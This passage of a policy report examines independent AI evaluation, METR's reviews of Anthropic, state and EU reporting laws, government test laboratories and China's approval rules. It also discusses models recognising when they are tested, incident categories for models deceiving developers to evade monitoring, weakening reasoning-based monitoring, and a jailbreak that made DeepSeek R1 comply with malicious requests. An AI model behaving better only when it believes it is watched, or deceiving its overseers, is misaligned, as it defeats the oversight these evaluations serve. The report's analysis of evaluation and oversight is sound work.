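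The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests this change helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also raised the money for the central pool themselves. A pool that factories had to pay into might work just as well, but nobody tested that.

### METR's review of Anthropic's February report

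Unlike the Gujarat auditors, METR takes no fees from the companies it examines. In May 2026 it published a review of part of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

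Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Small samples are a serious problem when the reassuring result is that nobody thinks a model can do a certain job. If 20 randomly chosen employees all say it can't, up to 14% of the whole workforce might still think it can, at 95% confidence.

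METR also thought Anthropic's question was too narrow, because AI could greatly speed up research, and create much of the same danger, well before it could do the research alone.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating an important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. A company can reach the right conclusion for reasons that would not hold next time, and a reader who saw only the conclusion could not tell.

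METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, so it wrote a second review of the anticipated changes. It published both reviews and told readers to rely on the first, which prevents a company from erasing criticism by correcting the text later. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case relied substantially on unpublished evidence, such as internal tests and monitoring. METR had seen some of this evidence but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

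METR had its own reasons to distrust staff surveys. In a 2025 experiment, it gave 16 experienced software developers 246 tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. According to the results quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI.

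The slowdown finding is out of date. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current models, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) discusses newer data on how AI speeds up developers. The developers' error in judging how much time AI saved them is more likely to have lasted, since better tools don't obviously improve that judgment.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

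From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, staff surveys, internal documents and about 15 interviews.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. Anthropic's own capability index gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

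Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the acceleration.

Access to unpublished data let METR include models that Anthropic had not released, which made its estimate higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had published earlier. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued as before. METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic published in August. It found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

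Staff again estimated a much bigger effect. Employees who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered informal Slack polls with little thought and because individual gains don't produce an equal gain for the company. For example, if half of a 100-day project is spent waiting for training runs that AI can't shorten, making the other half 12 times faster only cuts the project to about 54 days, an overall speed-up of 1.8 times.

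METR nevertheless depended on Anthropic for most of what it knew. It saw scores and sample tasks from the internal benchmarks behind the capability index. Two Anthropic researchers spent much of their time collecting and analysing data for the project. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and might have changed again with another month of access.

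METR's full report was about 100 pages long before Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, disclose that there had been redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. METR acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. That trust matters because researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret the evidence, so another competent team might have reached a different estimate from the same records.

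McCandlish was concerned about helping other developers go faster, partly for safety reasons. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he argued that doing so would increase the risks METR is worried about, and he called the redactions a tradeoff that the company was still assessing.

The argument is plausible but applies only to publication. Anthropic could show the full report to a second evaluator, or to officials bound to secrecy, without helping a competitor. Mowshowitz suggests Congress ask to see it and use a subpoena to get it.

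It is also unclear what will follow from evaluators' findings. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety framework. But Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the threshold, and METR can't make the company act.

### Four days with Astra

Most outside evaluators get far less access than METR did. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. OpenAI had agreed to five, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

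Short tests tend to make a model look safer than it is, because testers in a hurry are more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to find one that isn't there. Suppose testers would take ten working days on average to find a particular way of getting dangerous help from a model, with the same chance of finding it at any moment. They would have about a 33% chance of finding it within four working days and an 86% chance within twenty.

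SecureBio's experience seems fairly typical. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. He expects this to get worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, says the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator who refuses a four-day test may not get to test the system at all.

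The public knows about the four days because of AEF-1. The standard sets minimum conditions for an evaluation and includes questions about how the evaluator worked and any conflicts of interest. Several organisations have adopted it, and their answers help readers decide how much weight to give a result, but the answers don't oblige a company to give evaluators more time. In Gujarat, the auditors' conflict of interest was well known, yet they kept filing false reports until their incentives changed.

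METR has disclosed its ties to AI companies. Donors fund it, but the companies give it access to unreleased models and free use of their products. METR says this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It shares a research centre with some AI company employees, and some people who worked on one of its evaluations have close personal relationships with company staff. METR says it recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy.

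Some of this is hard to avoid. Only a few dozen organisations in the world do this work, and Robin Bloomfield, a British safety specialist, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. METR's record is mildly reassuring. It published a critical review of Anthropic's report in May and received much deeper access in August, so the criticism evidently didn't end the relationship. But this is only one evaluator and one company, and companies can choose not to invite evaluators they expect to be difficult.

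Accenture's conflict is more like the one in Gujarat. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict. There is no evidence that it has affected Accenture's judgement, but an unfavourable finding could put the firm's other work with Anthropic at risk.

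### Applying the Gujarat reforms to AI

| | Old system in Gujarat | New system in Gujarat | METR's November assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | The factory | The researchers, at random | Anthropic |
| Who paid | The factory | A central pool | METR's donors, while AI companies provide free access to models |
| Who repeated the measurements | Usually nobody | Independent engineers, for a random 20% | No second evaluator |
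| Who received the full report | The factory and the regulator | The factory and the regulator | Anthropic |

Current proposals mainly aim to give evaluators more access. In a few days with a finished model, evaluators can see what it does in certain tests. They can review a company's risk report to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and in several weeks with internal data they can find a trend that the company has understated. Evaluators based inside the company could also check whether staff follow its safety procedures from day to day. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several organisations work inside the company in this way, and Altman has said he is interested in a similar arrangement.

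Deeper levels of audit don't make an evaluator more independent and may make it less so. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own results are more hopeful, since the same audit firms became more honest when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent about three days a year at a factory, while an embedded evaluator might work beside the same engineers for months. Regular rotation would probably help, though limiting how long an auditor could stay with a client was not enough to keep auditors honest under the old system in Gujarat.

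The easiest reform to copy is appointment by an independent body, which could keep a list of qualified evaluators and assign them to companies. With so few candidates, the choice could not be very random, and a company might reasonably object to an evaluator with ties to a competitor. The company could be allowed to reject one name but not to pick its favourite. The accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 leaves open who will choose their auditors, so the signatories could still agree to this.

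A common pool would help with fees but would not remove every financial tie. Accenture could be paid from the pool for its evaluations and still want to protect its other work for Anthropic, so the rules would also have to restrict that work. For METR, which takes no fees, access matters more than money. A guaranteed minimum period with each model, which the company could not shorten after an unwelcome finding, would do more for METR's independence than a new source of funding.

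Repeat measurements are harder to arrange for AI. The engineers in Gujarat could measure the same chimney with the same equipment as the auditors. For AI, a second team could rerun a random sample of an evaluator's tests on the same version of a model. This would catch careless or invented results, but not a flaw in the tests themselves. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure we learn much from results beyond the specific settings of a test. If a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested, both teams will get the same misleading result.

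Two teams could work separately from the same records to make a broad judgement like METR's estimate of a doubled pace. If one arrived at a multiple of 1.4 and the other at 2.6, readers would learn how much the answer depends on who does the analysis. Paying evaluators for accuracy would make less sense for such judgements, because nobody has a correct figure to check the estimates against. Paying them to agree with each other would encourage them to give the conventional answer.

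The right to publish matters more in AI than it did in Gujarat. The Gujarat auditors reported to a regulator that could close a factory, so their reports could have an effect even if the public never read them. METR's full report went to Anthropic, so its findings can have consequences mainly through public pressure, which the redactions weaken. A company could reasonably keep technical details secret if a public authority received the complete report and could act on it. Without such an authority, evaluators need much stronger rights to publish their evidence.

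AI companies could adopt most of the Gujarat reforms without a new law. They could pay into a common fund, let an independent body assign the evaluators, and pay a second team to recheck some of the work. But they could still leave when the results became inconvenient, which is why Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and set how extensive they must be. Fathom, a nonprofit, has promoted legislation for independent organisations that would verify companies' work. The Gujarat experiment improved the information the state received, but the state required the audits, certified the auditors and punished the worst polluters, so the experiment did not test what honest auditors could achieve without a regulator.

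## What governments now require AI developers to report, and what they test themselves

Governments have begun to provide some of what Gujarat's regulator provided. Some require AI developers to publish information or submit it to officials, and others run laboratories that test the models. Governments often do only one of these. California requires reports but has no laboratory for testing frontier models. Britain has such a laboratory, but no law obliges developers to give it their models.

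### Four reporting laws

California was the first American state to pass such a law, with the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which has been in force since January 2026. New York followed with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois became the third in July with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports.

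The three states share most of their definitions. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large frontier developer is a developer of such a model that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The laws are about catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

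The European Union's AI Act dates from 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls into this category. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how companies can comply. They may sign it or show compliance in some other way.

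| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of frontier models; most duties fall only on large ones | As in California | As in California | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for systemic risk |
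| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | A summary of training data; under the code, summaries of safety documents where necessary |
| What they hand over | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | As in California, plus details of ownership | As in New York | Under the code, a full framework and a report on each model |
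| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Who checks | The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports | A new office in the Department of Financial Services reviews incident reports | An auditor hired by the company; state officials review incident reports | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test models |
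| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Common safety metric | None | None | None | None |

All three states also require developers to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours about an incident that puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

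The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. In Europe, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million. American fines for several violations can add up, and a lawsuit by a state attorney general would be more embarrassing than a fine, but the penalties in the American laws are far below the $20 billion that Volkswagen paid.

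### Required reports on self-selected measures

None of these laws specifies which figures companies must report. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a safety framework must cover, including how the company sets capability thresholds, protects its model weights and uses outside evaluators. It doesn't set the thresholds or specify which tests show that a model has reached one. An analysis by the California State Assembly says that the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures. Two companies could therefore both comply while testing for the same danger in different ways and reporting results that can't be compared.

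Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and model reports that New York and California require as identical, although New York asks companies to describe their practices "in detail". More importantly, New York's new office can consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it finds that they would help safety and transparency. It could probably use that power to require every large developer to report the same few figures each year, without a new law. California's agencies have no comparable power. Europe's Act calls for model evaluations that follow standardised protocols, but the code leaves companies to define their own levels of risk.

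The main effect of these laws is that a large developer that breaks its own framework now breaks the law in California, and will do so in New York from January. This could matter for the disagreement over whether Anthropic has crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy. Anthropic still makes that judgement first. But if the policy attaches a duty to crossing the threshold and Anthropic ignored that duty, the attorney general could sue, and a court would have to decide whether the threshold had been crossed. The unpublished "bar" that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra is different, because a company can lower a standard that isn't in its framework without breaking the framework.

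The drawback is that a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. All three states let developers rewrite their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. That is better than the unexplained revisions that Zhu found, but the states don't require the justification to be a good one. A minimum standard would remove most of the temptation to promise less, because it would apply however a company worded its framework.

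The laws should help most with companies that were publishing little. xAI broke a promise when it released Grok 4 in 2025 without a system card. Now a large developer can be fined for releasing a frontier model without summarising its risk assessments.

SB 53 may also apply to figures that developers publish voluntarily. It forbids a frontier developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, whether in required documents or elsewhere, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If a company published a reassuring figure about its control of AI agents while knowing that other figures contradicted it, the attorney general could argue that the figure was misleading. It is hard to predict how far a court would take this, since the figure would have to concern catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

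### Models below the line

The laws cover models based on the computing power used to train them, a criterion that may already be out of date. Kaplan says that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. The state laws include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. If Kaplan's totals also include these, most of those models aren't frontier models under California law.

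Anthropic would still need a framework if it has trained even one model above the threshold and has enough revenue. But it would not have to publish a report with each smaller model, and SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents involving those models. Anthropic publishes system cards for them anyway, which is more than the law requires, but a less careful company could leave them out of its reporting.

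California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions, but only the Legislature can change them. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered. The EU can cover more models because its compute threshold is a tenth of California's and the European Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users.

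### What counts as an incident

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

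New York and Illinois use the same list. Only the last item can apply before anyone is hurt. If someone stole the weights of the most capable model in the world and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first item. The European code more sensibly treats this as a serious cybersecurity breach, which a signatory must report within five days.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody and caused losses far below $1 billion, so SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report it only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth item describes. OpenAI seems to have noticed this gap in the list. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and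 expose its confidential information.

The deadlines also differ in when they start. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical incident after discovering it. New York's 72-hour deadline can start once the developer has enough information to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so a company can't gain time by leaving its investigation unfinished.

None of the state laws requires companies to report near misses, which is a common gap. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a review led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) for the China-based World Internet Conference, covered 24 countries. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The review used public information up to August 2026 and may have missed arrangements that governments keep confidential.

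### Illinois's auditors

From 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor once a year. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the audit's result.

These rules would stop the crudest kind of influence. But the company will still choose and pay its auditor and can replace it, as under Gujarat's old system. The Illinois Act doesn't provide for the state to assign auditors or for anyone to repeat a sample of their work. It is also unclear whether other business ties, such as Accenture's with Anthropic, count as a "financial interest".

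The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, and must assess the company's internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework is any good. SaferAI gave the median framework 18%, and a company that fully followed such a framework could still receive a clean report.

The best part of the scheme is the access it gives the auditor. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law and any other material it reasonably needs, though the company can require the auditor to read this material on company premises without taking notes. The company must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days.

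Under the Illinois Act, state officials don't automatically see more of an audit report than the public does. The company sends them the redacted copy, and the Act permits redactions even when they ask for access to the report. But it also exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes. Gujarat's regulator, by contrast, received every report in full.

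*Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Trahan, describes a bill in Congress that would go further. The federal government would license the verifiers, who could see unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to a cabinet secretary, who could consider an emergency order. The largest developers would still hire their own verifier, but the verifier would risk losing its licence as well as losing a client.

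### The first year of filings

Almost nothing that companies have sent to California is public. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page run by the state's emergency office (Cal OES), has a portal for confidential reports of incidents and of risks from the internal use of models. A large developer on the normal schedule should have filed about three summaries of these internal-use risks by now. SB 53 lets a company set another reasonable schedule by writing to the office, whereas New York's office has to agree to any change.

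These filings are exempt from California's public records law. The emergency office must report each year to the Legislature and the governor on the incidents it has reviewed. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due on 1 January 2027. New York's first report is due a year later, and Illinois's a year after that.

California will anonymise and aggregate the accounts, so if it reports four incidents, readers won't know whether four companies had one each or one company had all four. King and Lenox could compare companies only because the Toxics Release Inventory named every plant. Nobody outside government will be able to do the same with California's incident data. Security is a good reason to withhold the details of an incident, but it hardly applies to a count for each company published a year later.

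Documents that companies publish are easier to judge, but it is hard to find evidence that the law has changed them. All three states accept a system card as the required report if it contains the right information, so a company that already published thorough system cards may have had little to add. METR's comparison of the confidential and public versions of Anthropic's August risk report suggests that a company's confidential account can be more informative. It is not known whether California's officials receive anything as full as what METR saw, and the law requires only a summary.

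Employees are a further check because they know which figures their company left out. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for complaints, with monthly updates on the company's response. Illinois has similar protections, but the RAISE Act has none of its own.

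*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), notes that how California uses its law will matter elsewhere. New York is still preparing. Its office made its first full-time appointment in September, although staff from elsewhere in the state government were already working on the law, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

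Large developers must register in New York by 1 January and share the cost of running the office. The RAISE Act bars them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and a company doesn't have to show that its models are safe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, plus any fees owed.

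New York is also building some capacity to test AI. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a new centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help review companies' frameworks. The RAISE Act doesn't require developers to give the centre their unreleased models, so the centre will probably have to request access.

### Government laboratories that need permission

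The UK AI Security Institute, one of the two best-known government testers, is part of the British government's science and technology department and grew out of a taskforce set up in 2023. No statute gives it the right to examine a model, so it relies on agreements with developers, who often give it access before a release. It has more than 100 technical staff and had a budget of about £66 million in 2025, which makes it large in a field where many evaluators are small nonprofits.

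Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It also relies on agreements, and made the first ones with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Congress gave it up to $10 million that year. In 2025 the Trump administration gave the centre its present name and directed it to focus more on national security and assessing foreign models.

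These bodies can do more than a private evaluator in some ways. They don't depend on AI companies for money, and they can consult colleagues with classified knowledge of weapons. But like METR, they can see an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, and they can't stop a release.

In April 2026, the British institute published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking. The model succeeded 73% of the time on the institute's expert-level cybersecurity tasks. The institute also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. It was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in three of its ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

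Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do something, but not how reliably. With three successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The institute also pointed out that its simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company. Outsiders still had a measurement from a body that wasn't selling the model, on a test that Anthropic hadn't designed, though the result had no automatic consequence.

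A government can test a model without the developer's permission if the model's weights are public. In September 2025 the American centre published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

That is a large and useful finding, but the commerce secretary also presented the evaluation as proof of American superiority. Governments have their own interests, and a state that decides which models to test and which results to release can be as selective as a company. Publishing the test plan in advance and applying it to both domestic and foreign models would help prevent this.

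The EU's AI Office has legal powers that the British and American bodies lack. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from a developer and, if these aren't enough to assess compliance, to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require the developer to give access to the model through its ordinary interface, or to provide the source code. The Commission can then tell the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers are four months old, and their effect will depend largely on whether the office can recruit people able to use them.

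### Compulsory approval in China

In China, a company must get approval before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Interim rules in force since August 2023 require the company to carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The registration is formally a filing, but officials can test the service themselves and refuse to register it, so in practice it works as a licence. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed registration.

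Unlike the American states and the EU, China sets numerical standards. A technical document from 2024, which later became the basis of a national standard, lists 31 risks in five groups, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and infringement of personal rights. A company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and test its model on at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer.

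The last pair of figures is well designed. A company can't pass by making its model refuse everything, because the model would then fail on the questions it should answer. The sample is also large enough to be fairly reliable. If only 88% of a model's answers were acceptable in general, it would have about a 3% chance of reaching 90% on 1,000 random questions.

| | China's approval system |
|---|---|
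| Who chose the measure | The state |
| Who takes it | The company or a firm it hires, with further tests by officials |
| Who checks it | Provincial and national regulators |
| What follows from a bad result | The company can't offer the service to the public |

China shows that a government can impose common metrics on hundreds of AI services and make approval depend on them. But the Chinese metrics are poor evidence about catastrophic risk, because the state chose them mainly to control what the public reads. A standard that allows 100 bad answers in 1,000 may be reasonable for rude or inaccurate text, but it would be far too lax for instructions on making a biological weapon. The rules also don't apply to models that a company uses only for its own research, although much of the concern about AI-led development is about such models.

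### When a model recognises the test

A state laboratory faces the same scientific limits as a company or a nonprofit. Its tests can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but if the model fails, that may only mean that the testers didn't find the right approach. Tests of how a model tends to behave have a further problem, because the model may recognise that it is being tested.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from real-use transcripts in a set of 1,000. The score is the chance that a rater, given one transcript of each kind, finds the test more test-like, so guessing would give 0.50. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92. The models in that study are now well over a year old, and newer ones are probably better.

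Even a modest ability to recognise tests can distort a safety metric. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 1% of tasks that it takes to be real and never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the testers will measure a rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the true one. If its successor behaves the same in real use but recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.05%, and the new model appears four times safer.

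A law that made the metric compulsory could make matters worse. Developers would be under pressure to lower the measured rate, and a model that is better at spotting tests can lower it without behaving any better. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but testers then have to show that its behaviour is the same, which is much harder than recording a score.

One remedy has been to monitor a model's written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that this monitoring is becoming less dependable across frontier models, for the same two reasons Kaplan gave when discussing Anthropic's models. The institute doesn't think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet.

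Car regulators had a similar problem, and measuring emissions on ordinary roads did more to solve it than improving laboratory tests. The nearest equivalent for AI is examining records of models' real work, including work inside the companies that build them. Models are less likely to treat this work as a test, though they might still infer that they are being monitored. The three state laws require summaries of internal risk assessments but give officials no routine access to the underlying records. The EU's AI Office could request some of these records when investigating a model, but only if the developer had kept them.

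## The arguments for and against measurement by the state

Congress may soon decide how much further American law should go. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that their leaders want a bill on AI, though the White House may resist. In a post quoted in Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and still an adviser, takes the risks more seriously but thinks developers should manage them. According to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he thinks companies that can't make their products safe should step aside for others that can.

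Dario Amodei, who runs one of those companies, Anthropic, wants the law to do much more. In 2025 Anthropic supported laws that required only transparency, but in June 2026 Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for compulsory testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. In September he asked companies to admit embedded evaluators and agree on common standards while legislators worked on a law, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

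*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out five principles for that law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and a limit on the general pace of development. An agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would control the pace by setting capability thresholds that a model could pass only with matching improvements in safety. The state would then choose the measure as well as check it. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the essay proposes no values for the thresholds.

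### Flattering figures and figures that don't match

One argument for measurement by the state is that companies gain from looking safe. A company can choose which true figures to publish, and outsiders can't see the ones it leaves out, so its published figures will tend to make it look safer than it is, even if nobody lies. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission now at the Brookings Institution, writes in *The empty national AI policy framework*, "Power does not regulate itself." In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), he objects that the September accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

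Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, offers Meta as a precedent in *Slippery slop*. She says that Meta began setting up bodies to oversee its own conduct around 2018, apparently to keep the government away, and that jury trials have since shown it was concealing evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers.

The best argument for voluntary reporting is that it tests measures before the law requires them. Wildeford points out in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that airlines adopted many safety practices through their own associations before the government made them compulsory. Companies also publish unflattering information. Mowshowitz finds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that risk reports from Anthropic and OpenAI often contain something embarrassing or alarming.

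This is a good reason not to discourage voluntary reporting, but it isn't a reason to rely on it. Even so, the concern that companies will choose flattering figures doesn't by itself justify state measurement, since it would be enough for someone other than the company to decide in advance which figures it reports.

A similar argument for state measurement is that companies' own figures can be hard to compare. If two companies define an incident differently, their counts can't show which is safer, and neither has much reason to adopt the other's definition. *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears* (Hersey, 2025) reports that when companies began to publish the risk assessments they had promised in Seoul, Cohere concentrated on privacy, security and the effects of its models in different languages, while others wrote about more distant dangers. Lisa Soder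 of the think tank Interface complained about phrases such as "we may decide" and wanted the commitments put into law.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had just opened a voluntary alternative, a website where developers answer a standard set of questions and anyone can compare the results. Common definitions are therefore possible without a law. But a company can decline to take part, and two companies that answer the same question in words may not be counting the same thing. American chemical plants produced comparable figures because Congress told all of them what to count.

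### Companies that refuse and people who never chose the product

Voluntary reporting covers only companies that agree to take part, and those that refuse may be the ones whose metrics outsiders most need to see. In September, Amodei said he preferred regulation because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. By November, he was arguing that a single company that didn't comply could endanger the public.

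Competition can make even willing companies refuse. Suppose two developers would each gain $30 million in public trust if both published an honest count of serious incidents. If only one publishes, it loses $100 million in sales to the other. Silence is then the better choice for each, whatever its competitor does:

| | The competitor publishes | The competitor stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Gain $30 million | Lose $100 million |
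| Stay silent | Gain $100 million | No change |

A fine of more than $100 million for not publishing would make publishing the better choice in both columns, but the most California can impose for one violation is $1 million, which would not be enough. The amounts in the table are invented, but OpenAI's own rules account for the same problem. In 2025 the company said it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026).

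Outside evaluators also need the companies' permission to get access. Daniel Kokotajlo has complained that the companies hold all the bargaining power, which implies that better evaluators won't solve this problem. A legal right of access would remove the need for permission. The state can also punish a company for publishing a false figure, which neither an evaluator nor an industry association can do with much force.

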